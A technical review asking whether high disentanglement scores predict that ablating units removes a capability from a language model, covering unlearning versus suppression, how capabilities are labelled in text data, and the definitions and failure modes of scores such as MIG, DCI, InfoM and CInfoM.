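# Do high disentanglement scores predict that ablating units removes a capability?

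## What the score measures and what removal requires

A neural network turns an input into an output through many small components, and training usually determines which information each component carries. Researchers call a network disentangled when each component tracks only one property of the input. For example, one component might track an object's colour and another its size, and neither would help predict the other property. A disentanglement score measures how close a network comes to this. To compute one, researchers record how active each component is on a large set of labelled inputs and estimate how much its activity reveals about each label. The score is high when every component is informative about only one of the labelled properties.

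Suppose a developer wants to remove a capability from a language model with a high disentanglement score. The model might contain too much information about dangerous biology, and the developer might be about to publish its weights (the numbers that training produced), which would let anyone run and alter the model. If each component carries a single kind of information, the developer could find the ones that carry information about biology, set them to zero and release the rest. Whether a high score justifies this depends on what the score measures and what must be true for deletion to work.

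### Units, factors and capabilities

A *unit* is any component that an engineer can switch off individually, such as a single neuron, an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information between positions in a text) or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that a second network has learned to isolate). In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained small language models on Wikipedia. Each model has 16 blocks, with 32 attention heads and 4,096 hidden neurons per block, or about 66,000 units in total.

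A *factor* is a labelled variable that describes the data. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) suggests size, ear length, and whether the animal has feet or fins as factors for pictures of animals. Factors for sentences could be tense and topic.

A unit is *modular* if its activity depends on at most one factor, and *mixed-selective* if it depends on several. In a toy task from *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), a network sees an image with one lit pixel and has to report which region the pixel is in and where it lies within that region. A unit is modular if, for example, its activity changes when the pixel moves to the same spot in another region but not when it moves within a region. A unit that responds only to the top left corner of the third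 region is mixed-selective, because its activity depends on both the region and the position within it.

*Ablating* a unit means setting its output or its weights to zero, or fixing its output at its average, so that it no longer carries information about the input.

A *capability* is the ability to perform a type of task. Researchers measure it by accuracy on examples of the task or by loss, which for a language model is its error in predicting the next piece of text. The *forget set* contains data for the capability they want to remove, and the *retain set* contains data for everything they want to keep. In one experiment, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses Korean documents as the forget set and English documents as the retain set. In another, it tries to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. It is often unclear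 where to draw the line between the two sets. For example, *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) asks whether a request to forget bomb-making covers only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry as well.

Factors and capabilities are different but easy to confuse. Whether a document is in Korean is a factor that a single neuron could record, while writing Korean takes vocabulary, grammar and much else. A score computed with the label "Korean" describes how the network records that factor, and the units that record it may be a small part of what the network uses to write Korean.

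### Removal and suppression

An ablated model that fails every question in the forget set may have lost the capability, or it may only have stopped showing it. After *removal*, the model would have to learn the capability again. *Suppression* leaves the capability in place but keeps the model from showing it, as when a developer trains a model to answer "I don't know" to any question about biology. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang and Lee, 2026) points out that tests of a model's outputs cannot tell the two apart, since a model can keep information internally that its answers never reveal. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes a stage between suppression and true forgetting, in which the internal traces of the knowledge have weakened but not disappeared.

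Suppression might be good enough for a model that stays behind a company's own interface. It is weak protection once other people have the weights, because they can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on data of their choice). A *relearning test* simulates this by fine-tuning the model on a small amount of forget data and measuring how fast the capability comes back.

The usual yardstick for removal is a *data-filtered model*, which developers train from scratch on the same data with the forget data left out. Such a model usually still knows something about the subject, so the target score is above zero. For example, a model that never saw an article labelled as biology will still have learned some biology from articles about medicine. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a model that refuses every question can score lower on the forget set than one that never saw the data, and be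 further from the goal for that reason. They give the harder example of a model that learned mathematical reasoning partly from worked solutions its developer had no right to use. Making the model fail on those same problems proves little, because it may still solve other hard problems that a model trained without the solutions could not.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting the influence of a precisely specified set of training data, and would call most attempts to delete a capability something else. The distinction is sound, but any deletion has a limit. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may rebuild a dangerous capability by combining harmless knowledge that it kept. A data-filtered model could do the same. Matching the data-filtered model therefore means that the model is no better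 off for having once learned the capability, but doesn't guarantee that it can't regain it.

### Three conditions for deletion

Ablating a set of units removes a capability, and only that capability, if three things hold:

1. The units carry little else. If a neuron contributes to Korean grammar and also to English punctuation, zeroing it damages the model's English.
2. Nothing outside the units carries the capability. If a later layer holds a second copy of the multiplication table, the model may go on multiplying, or may start again after a few steps of fine-tuning. Information about the capability that remains available outside the ablated units is *leakage*.
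3. The network's output depends on the units. A neuron can track the tense of a sentence perfectly while no later layer makes any use of it, and then ablating it changes nothing.

A fault in the second or the third can produce the same symptom. An ablation may have no effect because the units weren't contributing to the capability, or because they were but a copy elsewhere compensated for their loss.

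Existing definitions of success differ in how many of these conditions they cover. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on experiments inside networks, counts an ablation as successful if it produces the expected failure and leaves other behaviour unchanged. For example, ablating the concept "dog" should make a network caption pictures of dogs badly and caption everything else as before. An ablation can pass this test only if the units carry little else and the output depends on them. But it could pass even if another layer holds a dormant copy of the concept that fine-tuning could revive. Barez and colleagues cover more of these conditions, because their requirements for unlearning include that harmless abilities stay intact and that the lost knowledge is hard to relearn.

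### Which of the conditions a score addresses

A disentanglement score comes close to measuring whether each unit carries little besides one factor. But it covers only labelled factors, so a unit that carries tense together with some unlabelled skill can look perfectly modular. A single score for a whole network is also usually an average, so a network in which nearly all units are modular will score well even if the few mixed-selective units are the ones that carry the capability in question.

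A high score doesn't show whether units outside the chosen ones also carry the capability, because modularity limits how many factors a unit may carry but not how many units may carry a factor. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) make this explicit in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. In the networks they analyse, replacing a neuron with four copies of itself, each with half the activity, leaves both performance and energy use unchanged. All four copies are modular, yet ablating one of them removes very little.

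A separate property, *completeness* (some authors call it compactness), is how far the information about one factor sits in one unit instead of spreading over many. Some scores reward it, including the mutual information gap. *GDLAM* (2026), a study of how to represent a robot's movements, explains that this gap is high when a single unit stands out as the one informative about a factor, and low when several units share the information. Ridgeway and Mozer argued against making completeness part of the definition of disentanglement, using the example of an object's orientation. A network can store the angle as one number, but then 359 degrees and 1 degree look far apart although they are nearly the same orientation. Storing the sine and the cosine in two units avoids the problem. This is a good reason to tolerate spread when the aim is a useful representation, but it also means that a high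 modularity score doesn't show how many units a deletion must cover.

The measurements behind the score show which units are informative about the target. Ablating all of them is a much better plan than ablating only the best one, but it can still miss information that no unit holds alone. For example, one neuron's activity might be a large number unrelated to any labelled factor, and another's might be the same number plus a small amount that encodes the tense of the sentence. Each neuron reveals next to nothing about tense when checked alone, but subtracting the first from the second recovers it exactly, and the next layer can easily do that subtraction. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) criticizes most existing scores for testing neurons one at a time and so missing information that several hold jointly.

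Information about a factor can also survive ablation if that factor is correlated with another in the data. *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review by Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), gives the example of fruit pictures, where type and colour are different ideas but statistically dependent. Ablating every unit that carries colour would still leave the units that carry type, and these support a good guess at colour because most bananas are yellow.

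Most scores are computed from unit activity and labels, without the network's output, so they don't measure whether the output depends on the units. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, note that measures of this type register the amount of information in a unit regardless of how the unit encodes it. Later layers may be unable to read that encoding, or may not use it. Finding out requires an intervention such as ablation, which Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, describe as a way to learn how much clearly tuned neurons matter. The experimenter silences a neuron and measures what happens to the output.

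### Where the scores come from

None of this is a defect in the scores as their inventors meant them. One line of work began in representation learning, the study of how networks encode data. Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed their scores in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* so that researchers could compare models on an equal footing when the true factors are known. Until then, researchers usually judged whether a representation was disentangled by looking at it. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise describe the scores as tools for comparing methods, choosing between models and tuning settings.

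The other motive came from neuroscience. Some neurons in the brain respond to one recognisable thing, such as the animal's position or the direction of an edge, and many others respond to mixtures. Whittington and colleagues, and later Dorrell and colleagues, wanted to explain when a network forms single-purpose neurons, so they needed to measure how single-purpose its neurons were. Dorrell and colleagues devised conditional information-theoretic modularity (CInfoM), which discounts information a neuron carries about one factor only because that factor is correlated with another.

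None of these works offers its score as a guarantee that deleting units will remove a capability. Redundancy was harmless for their purposes, and Ridgeway and Mozer welcomed it because it makes training easier. But redundancy is a problem for someone who wants to delete a capability, because the capability can survive in any copy that remains.

### Why one might still expect a link

There is a reasonable argument that a high score should predict a clean ablation. If every unit in a network carries exactly one factor, the units can be sorted into groups, one per factor. Ablating the target's group then removes no information about the other factors, because none of it was in that group. This sorting is impossible in a network full of mixed-selective units, because any unit that carries the target also carries something else. Each additional unit ablated removes a little more of the target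 but also does a little more damage to other factors.

Wybitul and colleagues describe this as a long-held intuition in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. They distinguish two properties that people often confuse: localization, which is where in the network a piece of knowledge resides, and entanglement, which is how much structure it shares with the knowledge one wants to keep. A disentanglement score is closer to a measure of entanglement. Ablation also requires localization, since one has to know which units to switch off. Localization should be easier in a highly modular network, because the measurements that produce the score also show which factor each unit carries. Similar reasoning lies behind gradient routing, a training method in which chosen data may update only chosen parts of the network. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025)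 use a variant to steer unwanted knowledge into reserved units, which they then set to zero.

The argument gives good reason to think that ablating the units assigned to the target will spare the rest of the network, but much weaker reason to think that it will remove the target. We can infer removal only if that set of units is complete, no combination of the remaining units reveals the target, and the labels captured the capability in the first place. Wybitul and colleagues come closest to testing the intuition directly, but they apply standard unlearning methods instead of ablating units, and they measure the separation between whole domains of text, not how modular each unit is. No published study appears to follow one set of networks from a score on labelled factors through ablation to relearning, so the evidence has to come from experiments that each test part of this sequence.

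## Finding labels for a capability in a language model

Researchers can compute a disentanglement score only if they know the value of every factor for every input. They often know these values for images because they made the images themselves. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) used eight data sets of this kind in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. In one, dSprites, a program picks a shape, a size, an angle and a position and then draws the picture. The labels record these choices, so they contain no mistakes. The program can also hold one factor fixed while it varies the rest, which some scores require.

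Text from the web has no record of factor values because its writers didn't pick them from a list. Researchers also don't agree on which capabilities such a list should contain.

### No agreed list of capabilities

Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, divide the capabilities of language models into 14 domains, such as memory and moral reasoning, and 91 subskills. They took the domains from the study of human cognition and do not claim that language models are organised the same way internally. The domains also overlap. Moral reasoning builds on theory of mind (working out what other people believe and intend), because judging an action often requires knowing what the person meant to do. The list suits its purpose of organising research and tests, but it works poorly for a disentanglement score, because a unit that represents what two labels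 share will count as mixed-selective however neatly the network is organised.

Other researchers derive the list from test results. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. The number of factors found ranges from one to eight. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds a single factor that explains 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on 10 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier analyses, one of which found three factors and the other two. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds eight, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), one number per model predicts benchmark scores well,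 but a related analysis found a second component that distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

The number of factors depends on the benchmarks, the models and the rule for when to stop adding factors. A bigger problem is that factor analyses of benchmark scores compare models with one another. If larger models are better at both chemistry and poetry, the analysis will assign the two to one factor, even if they depend on separate neurons in every model. So factor analysis can't supply the labels for a score computed inside a single model.

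### Why a capability is not one factor

Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's ability to answer questions about how dangerous viruses spread. Answering one might take reading, arithmetic, general biology and a specialised fact. Only the specialised fact is specific to the target, but a single label, "question about dangerous viruses", covers all four. If the other questions in the data contain fewer numbers, units that do arithmetic will look informative about the label, and a developer who ablates them will damage the model's arithmetic. Fang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in testing, where a model may fail a reasoning task because of poor reasoning, memory or attention.

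Labelling each part of a capability separately would help, but nobody can list all the parts. Carbonneau and colleagues discuss a similar case in speech, where a speaker's voice print depends on pitch, speaking rate and other properties that even experts can't fully list. For composite factors like this, they advise measuring modularity rather than completeness, because a high modularity score still indicates that the parts sit in a defined subset of the units. This works for a factor whose parts belong to it alone, but a capability shares many of its parts with other capabilities, so there may be no set of units that holds all of it and nothing else.

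### What the available labels record

Generated text has labels most like those of the image data sets. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generate sentences from a grammar that sets each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Shilov and colleagues had a language model translate simple English stories into Spanish. They know the language of every document, and because the same stories appear in both languages, a unit that responds to Spanish is unlikely to be responding to their subject instead. Researchers could also ask a language model for stories on chosen topics, but then the label records the topic they asked for, and the story may not stay on it.

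Labels for generated text mostly describe attributes, not capabilities. Tense, for example, is easy to label, but no developer needs to delete it. Writing Spanish is a capability, but it is unusually easy to separate because many Spanish words never occur in English text. Even perfect labels describe only the inputs, not where the network stores the knowledge.

The easiest label to get for real text is a document's source. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models that know little medicine but plenty of biology. For their test sets, they took medical text from PubMed, biology text from bioRxiv, and text on other subjects from arXiv and PhilPapers. They then had a language model remove non-medical documents from the medical set and medical documents from the other sets, because source is not a reliable guide to content.

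Texts from the same source also tend to share a style. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a model with little knowledge of biological threats. They started from 24,453 papers on threat-related topics and 66,360 papers on general biology. Nearly all the labelled threat-related text was from scientific papers, so a classifier trained to separate it from web pages could learn to recognise scientific papers instead of threat-related content. A disentanglement score has the same weakness, since a unit that detects academic prose would look like a unit for biological threats. To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles.

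Shilov and colleagues used a topic classifier that sorts Wikipedia articles into 64 topics, and they kept only the highest-scoring topic for each article. This labels every article with little effort, but an article about a disease may be labeled as medicine and not as biology. Models can learn biology from such articles too. A model trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment was worse at predicting biology text than a model trained without only the biology articles. Gradient routing can compensate for some missing labels during training, but a disentanglement score is computed from the labels as they are.

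Labelling individual tokens (words or pieces of words) works better for mixed documents. Rathi and Radford did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a language model's activity into many learned features. One language model described each feature and another picked out the medical ones, of which 600 passed a quality check. Rathi and Radford labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. This labels the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than only "catheter". They then trained a small classifier to predict these labels from context, since only context shows whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computer security. The classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens.

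There is good evidence that these finer labels follow the capability more closely. When Rathi and Radford filtered training data by token, the models lost as much medical ability as with filtering by document, and kept more of their ability in biology. But they acknowledge that the classifier finds text *about* medicine, while they wanted text that *improves* medical ability. A passage can improve medical ability without containing any medical knowledge. Anyone who uses this method to compute a disentanglement score should take the labels from a different model, because features will score well almost automatically against labels derived from those same features.

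Benchmark questions come closest to the capability itself, because they show whether a model can do something and not just what a text is about. But models can often answer them without the capability. O'Brien and colleagues tested three language models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark on threat-related biology with four options per question. When shown the options without the questions, the models chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. All three chose correctly on the same 405 questions, 32% of the benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

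A unit that is active when a model answers correctly might therefore track skill at multiple-choice tests. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions from one version of the benchmark, and in another they had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Both changes make the benchmark a better measure of factual knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues note that actual biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as using tools.

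### When most flagged documents are harmless

Keyword lists are fast enough to run on hundreds of millions of documents. O'Brien and colleagues built one by having a language model extract technical terms from the threat-related papers, and they measured how often it was wrong. They kept 6,178 of the terms and flagged any document that contained at least two. The list includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so it was bound to flag harmless documents.

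Two numbers describe the errors. *Recall* is the share of threat-related documents that the list flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged documents that are threat-related. On a test set of papers, rewritten papers and web pages, recall was 98% and precision was 44%. (Shilov and colleagues attribute these figures to a classifier, but they belong to the keyword list alone. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier as a separate second step.)

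Of every 100 documents that the keyword list flagged, 56 were not about biological threats. A unit that is active on exactly the flagged documents would look like a perfect detector of the target, even though most of those documents would be ordinary biology and other harmless text. The developer is looking for a unit that is active on exactly the threat-related documents. That unit would agree with the list on only 55% of the test set and look like a poor detector, so a developer who trusted the list would ablate the first unit instead.

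The list is even less precise on the web, because threat-related documents are much rarer there than in the test set, where they made up about 36% of documents. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model judge about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and it considered only 11% of them threat-related.

These errors did little harm to O'Brien and colleagues' project, because they used the list to filter training data, where a false alarm removes one harmless document out of hundreds of millions. On the version of the benchmark without the 405 easily guessed questions, a model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.0%. A model trained without any flagged documents scored 35.4%, and one trained with only the flagged documents that the classifier accepted added back scored 35.3%. In a disentanglement score, however, false alarms change what the label means, so labels that are good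 enough for filtering may not be good enough for choosing units to ablate.

### A score depends on which factors have labels

Even accurate labels can give a misleading score if an important factor is unlabeled. For example, a neuron might respond equally strongly to the past tense and to legal language. If researchers have labels for tense, voice and sentiment but not for legal language, the neuron will appear informative only about tense, so it will get a perfect score.

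The formulas, which Carbonneau and colleagues set out, show how much depends on the list of labels. In Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score, a unit gets

D = 1 + Σ p log p

where *p* is the share of the unit's predictive importance that goes to each factor, the sum runs over all labelled factors, and the base of the logarithm is the number of labelled factors, *M*. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score uses mutual information, which measures how much the unit's activity reveals about a factor. One squares the mutual information for every factor except the strongest, adds up the squares, divides by (*M* − 1) times the square for the strongest factor, and subtracts the result from 1. If the factors are independent and the neuron carries nothing besides tense and legal language, it scores as follows:

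| Labelled factors | Eastwood and Williams | Ridgeway and Mozer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense, voice, sentiment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus legal language | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| The same, plus legal language and six unrelated factors | 0.70 | 0.89 |

The neuron is the same in every row. Its score drops when legal language gets a label and rises again when the researchers add six unrelated factors. This happens because both formulas give zero to a unit that responds equally to every labelled factor, and a unit that responds to only two factors is further from that case when the list is longer. Scores computed from different lists of labels are therefore not comparable, and a long list of irrelevant labels can make a network look more disentangled than it is.

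*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes something like this in a real model, the early language model BERT. The researchers chose a neuron in the last layer and read the sentences from one data set that activated it most. These sentences seemed to share a single simple concept. When the researchers repeated this with other data sets, the same neuron seemed to encode a different concept each time. Anyone who had labelled only the concept from one data set would have considered the neuron pure.

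Carbonneau and colleagues tested how missing labels affect the scores. They built an artificial representation in which each of eight units carries exactly one of eight factors, then hid some of the labels. Most scores correctly stayed at their maximum, but Ridgeway and Mozer's fell because it doesn't discount units that carry none of the labelled factors. This matters for language models, where there may be only a handful of labels for tens of thousands of units. The test didn't include units that mix a labelled factor with an unlabelled one. A better formula can't detect this mixing, because the data contain no record of the unlabelled factor.

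### Why researchers cannot skip the labels

Locatello and colleagues proved that no method can be guaranteed to discover the factors from unlabeled data alone unless it makes further assumptions about the data.

For example, take two independent factors, *a* and *b*, that each follow the same normal distribution centred on zero. Define two new quantities, (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. These are also independent and follow the same distribution, and we can describe any input equally well with either pair. A network with one unit for *a* and one for *b* is perfectly disentangled if *a* and *b* are the true factors, but each unit mixes both factors if the new pair are the true ones. The data look the same either way, so a method that uses only the data can't determine which pair is right. The theorem shows that any set of two or more independent, continuously varying factors has infinitely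 many alternatives that fit the data equally well, in which each new factor depends on all the old ones.

Learning without labels can still succeed if the method builds in an assumption that happens to be true of the data. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, assume that only a few features are active at a time, which may well be roughly true of language. But the theorem implies that a developer can't assume a method has succeeded, and checking takes labels. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 14,000 models with six methods that use no labels. The random starting point and the settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. All of these models worked on images, so the results for language models could differ. Still, Rathi and Radford needed something similar to labels even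 with a sparse autoencoder, because a language model had to decide which of the autoencoder's features were medical.

### Checking the labels

Before relying on a score, a developer can check whether the labels mean what they seem to mean. One way is to choose the units on one kind of text and test them on another. If a unit distinguishes threat-related papers from other papers but fails on lectures with the same content, it is probably tracking academic style. The two sets of text have to be separate. O'Brien and colleagues kept every rewritten version of a paper in the same part of their data as the original, because otherwise a classifier could pass the test by recognising papers it had already seen.

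The developer should also add distractor factors, which are labels for things that tend to accompany the target. For biological threats, these might include general biology, academic style, document length and the presence of numbers. The distractors should be things the units could plausibly carry information about, since unrelated ones only push the score up, as they did for the neuron that responds to legal language. The developer should then compare how much each candidate unit reveals about the target and about the strongest distractor, rather than look at the new average. Carbonneau and colleagues likewise recommend measuring disentanglement for each factor separately.

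The developer can measure how much labelling errors matter by adding some on purpose. Rathi and Radford flipped a share of their labels at random before filtering. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the labels were nearly right, but added errors did less harm when the labels were already bad. The same experiment on a disentanglement score would show how much the score depends on accurate labels. It would probably understate the effect of real labelling errors, though, because they aren't random and a keyword list, for example, makes the same mistake on every document about vaccines.

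Finally, the developer can label the same documents in two ways and compare the labels. The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues flagged 8.42% of the documents in their main training set. Only 0.94% of the set remained when their classifier also had to give a document at least a 50% chance of being threat-related. If we assume that the classifier would have agreed with the list about every unflagged document, the two methods agree on more than 92% of all documents but on only 11% of the flagged ones. Agreement on flagged documents is therefore the better measure when the target is rare. It also depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. In the data for the last stage of training, the classifier confirmed 22% of the flagged documents at a threshold of 50%, and 53% at a threshold of about 1%.

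Agreement between the keyword list and the classifier is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues used the same language model to compile the keyword list and to label many of the web documents that trained the classifier, so both methods could repeat that model's mistakes. Labels from human experts would be a better comparison. If a unit seems to detect only biological threats under the keyword labels but not under the experts' labels, it probably tracks technical vocabulary, and ablating it would mostly damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

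## Computing the score when factors are correlated

The labels available for text are usually correlated, as academic style and biological threats were in O'Brien and colleagues' data. A unit that responds only to academic style therefore gives some information about threats, which wrongly lowers many disentanglement scores. Dorrell and colleagues designed CInfoM to avoid this mistake. It builds on several older scores, all but one of which are based on two quantities from information theory.

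### Entropy and mutual information

The *entropy* of a factor measures how uncertain its value is:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability of each value. The result is in bits. A factor that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, a factor that is yes for 90% of inputs has 0.469 bits, and a factor that never changes has none.

Suppose half the documents in a data set are fiction and half are non-fiction, with 90% of the fiction in the past tense and 90% of the non-fiction in the present tense. Half the documents are then in each tense, so tense has an entropy of 1 bit. Given the genre, one tense has a probability of 90%, so only 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain. This remainder is the *conditional entropy*, written H(tense | genre).

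*Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty, here 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. It is the same whether we use genre to predict tense or tense to predict genre. Likewise, the mutual information between a unit and a factor is the amount by which knowing the unit's activity reduces uncertainty about the factor. Unlike ordinary correlation, it detects any kind of relationship, including one where the unit is most active at both extremes of a factor and inactive in between.

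### What each score rewards

Locatello and colleagues note that computing scores of this kind takes two steps. Researchers first fill in a table showing how strongly each unit relates to each factor, then reduce the table to one number. The scores differ mainly in whether researchers compare units or factors in the second step.

For each factor, the *mutual information gap* takes the mutual information with the most informative unit, subtracts the mutual information with the second most informative unit, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over factors. It rewards completeness but can miss mixing altogether. If one unit holds both tense and genre and the other units carry no information about either, the gap is 1. The score can also be low when no unit mixes factors. When Carbonneau and colleagues stored each factor in two identical units, the gap was 0, although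 no unit carried more than one factor.

Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score (formula given in the discussion of missing labels) compares factors within each unit, so copies of a unit don't lower it. But the score squares the mutual information, which shrinks smaller values relative to the largest. With two factors, a unit that carries half as much information about the second as about the first still gets 0.75. Carbonneau and colleagues found the score too high in most of their experiments.

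Eastwood and Williams's scores are known as DCI, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Researchers train a model, often a set of decision trees, to predict each factor from all units together, and record how important each unit was to each prediction. The disentanglement formula, also given above, asks how far a unit's importance is concentrated on one factor. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction:

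C = 1 + Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is each unit's share of the total importance for one factor, and the base of the logarithm is the number of units. With random forests (collections of decision trees), Carbonneau and colleagues measured a completeness of 0.7 when each factor had two identical units and 0.4 when it had four, while disentanglement stayed at 1. Informativeness is simply how accurate the predictions are.

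The overall disentanglement score weights units by their total importance, so silent units have no effect, but this weighting also hides missing factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a network represents some of the factors perfectly and drops the rest, its disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 as the sample grows. A network can therefore have near-perfect DCI disentanglement and completeness scores even if none of the measured units represents the target factor.

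More worrying for language models, DCI disentanglement can be high when a network has many more units than labelled factors, even if every unit mixes all the factors. Joshi and colleagues built representations with only such mixed units. The score was about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many units as factors and about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the units were just as mixed. With more units to choose from, the predictor can probably find a few that happen to lie close to each factor.

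*InfoM* measures modularity, using the *mutual information ratio* of Whittington and colleagues. Each entry in its table is the mutual information between a unit and a factor divided by the factor's entropy, which gives the share of the factor's uncertainty that the unit removes. For each unit, one divides the largest entry by the sum of all its entries. If *R* is the average of this ratio over units and *M* is the number of labelled factors, then

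InfoM = (*R* − 1/*M*) / (1 − 1/*M*)

The last step rescales the result, because a unit that is equally informative about all *M* factors has a ratio of 1/*M* and should score 0. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, which introduced InfoM, uses this ratio instead of the gap between the two largest entries because the gap ignores all the other entries. For example, a unit with entries of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 has the same gap as one with entries of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but InfoM is 0.56 for the first unit and 0.20 for the second.

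### What goes wrong when factors are correlated

Suppose a network with two units processes the documents from the earlier example. Unit 1 is on whenever the document is in the past tense, and unit 2 is on whenever it is fiction, so the network is as modular as possible.

Unit 1 removes all uncertainty about tense, so its entry for tense is 1. Because tense predicts genre, unit 1 also removes 0.531 of the uncertainty about genre. Its ratio is 1 / (1 + 0.531) = 0.653, and unit 2 has the same ratio by symmetry. With two factors, InfoM is (0.653 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.31.

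This is the highest InfoM that any unit with complete information about tense could get on these data, since knowing the tense always gives 0.531 bits about genre. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) makes the general point that if factors are dependent, a unit can't be fully informative about one of them and also modular in the usual sense.

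InfoM can also be too high. Let *a* and *b* be two normally distributed factors with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation *r*, and let a unit's activity equal *a* − *rb*. Subtracting *rb* removes the part of *a* that *b* predicts, so the unit has no mutual information with *b*. InfoM would be 1, even though changing *b* alone changes the unit's activity.

### Building CInfoM

CInfoM replaces each entry in the table with the information a unit gives about a factor to someone who already knows all the other factors. Information theory calls this *conditional mutual information*. Dorrell and colleagues calculate it as a difference:

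I(unit; factor | other factors) = I(unit; all factors) − I(unit; other factors)

The first term on the right is the information the unit carries about all the factors together, and the second is the information it carries about all of them except the one in question. The difference is the information that only this factor can account for.

For unit 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Unit 1 reveals 1 bit about tense and genre together, because its activity is a copy of tense and has only 1 bit of entropy.
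2. It reveals 0.531 bits about genre alone. The conditional information about tense is therefore 1 − 0.531 = 0.469 bits.
3. It reveals 1 bit about tense alone, so the conditional information about genre is 1 − 1 = 0.
4. One then divides each result by the conditional entropy of its factor, which is the most that anyone could still learn about it. This gives 0.469 / 0.469 = 1 for tense and 0 / 0.469 = 0 for genre.

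The remaining steps are the same as for InfoM. Unit 1's largest entry divided by the sum of its entries is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. Unit 2's ratio is also 1, so the average is 1, and rescaling gives a CInfoM of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1.0.

This is the right answer to the question of what each unit codes. If one looks only at past-tense documents, unit 1 is always on, whether the document is fiction or not. It gives information about genre only because of how tense and genre happen to go together in these documents, and in a data set where they were independent, the same unit would give none. InfoM of 0.31 is a correct statement about how well an observer could guess each factor, but it describes the documents as much as the network. (The information that unit 2 gives about tense still matters for deletion, because it remains when unit 1 is gone.)

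### Telling pure units from mixed ones

For comparison, a second network processes a data set in which tense and genre are independent. Unit 1 has four levels of activity. The upper two indicate one tense and the lower two indicate the other. Within each pair, the level indicates the genre, but it is wrong 10% of the time. Unit 2 works the same way with tense and genre swapped, so both units are mixed-selective.

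The table compares the two networks on each score, calculated from its definition. It also includes *minimality*, which Almudévar and Ortega propose for dependent factors. Minimality is the unit's mutual information with its strongest factor divided by the entropy of the unit's activity, so it is 1 only if the unit carries no other information.

| Score | Pure units, correlated factors | Mixed units, independent factors |
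| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information gap | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DCI disentanglement, using one decision tree per factor | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| InfoM | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Minimality | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| CInfoM | 1.00 | 0.31 |

Four of the six scores can't distinguish the networks. DCI scores the pure units correctly but not the mixed ones. The tree that predicts tense needs only unit 1, so it doesn't use the tense information in unit 2, and DCI doesn't lower unit 2's score for containing it.

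Conditioning also detects a kind of mixing that mutual information with single factors misses. Suppose tense and genre are independent, and a unit is on for past-tense fiction and present-tense non-fiction but off for the other two combinations. Its activity gives no information about tense alone or genre alone, but it determines the tense once the genre is known, and vice versa. Both of its conditional entries are 1, so its CInfoM is correctly 0. CInfoM still doesn't capture information that several units hold jointly, a separate problem that *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* raises, because each entry in its table describes a single unit.

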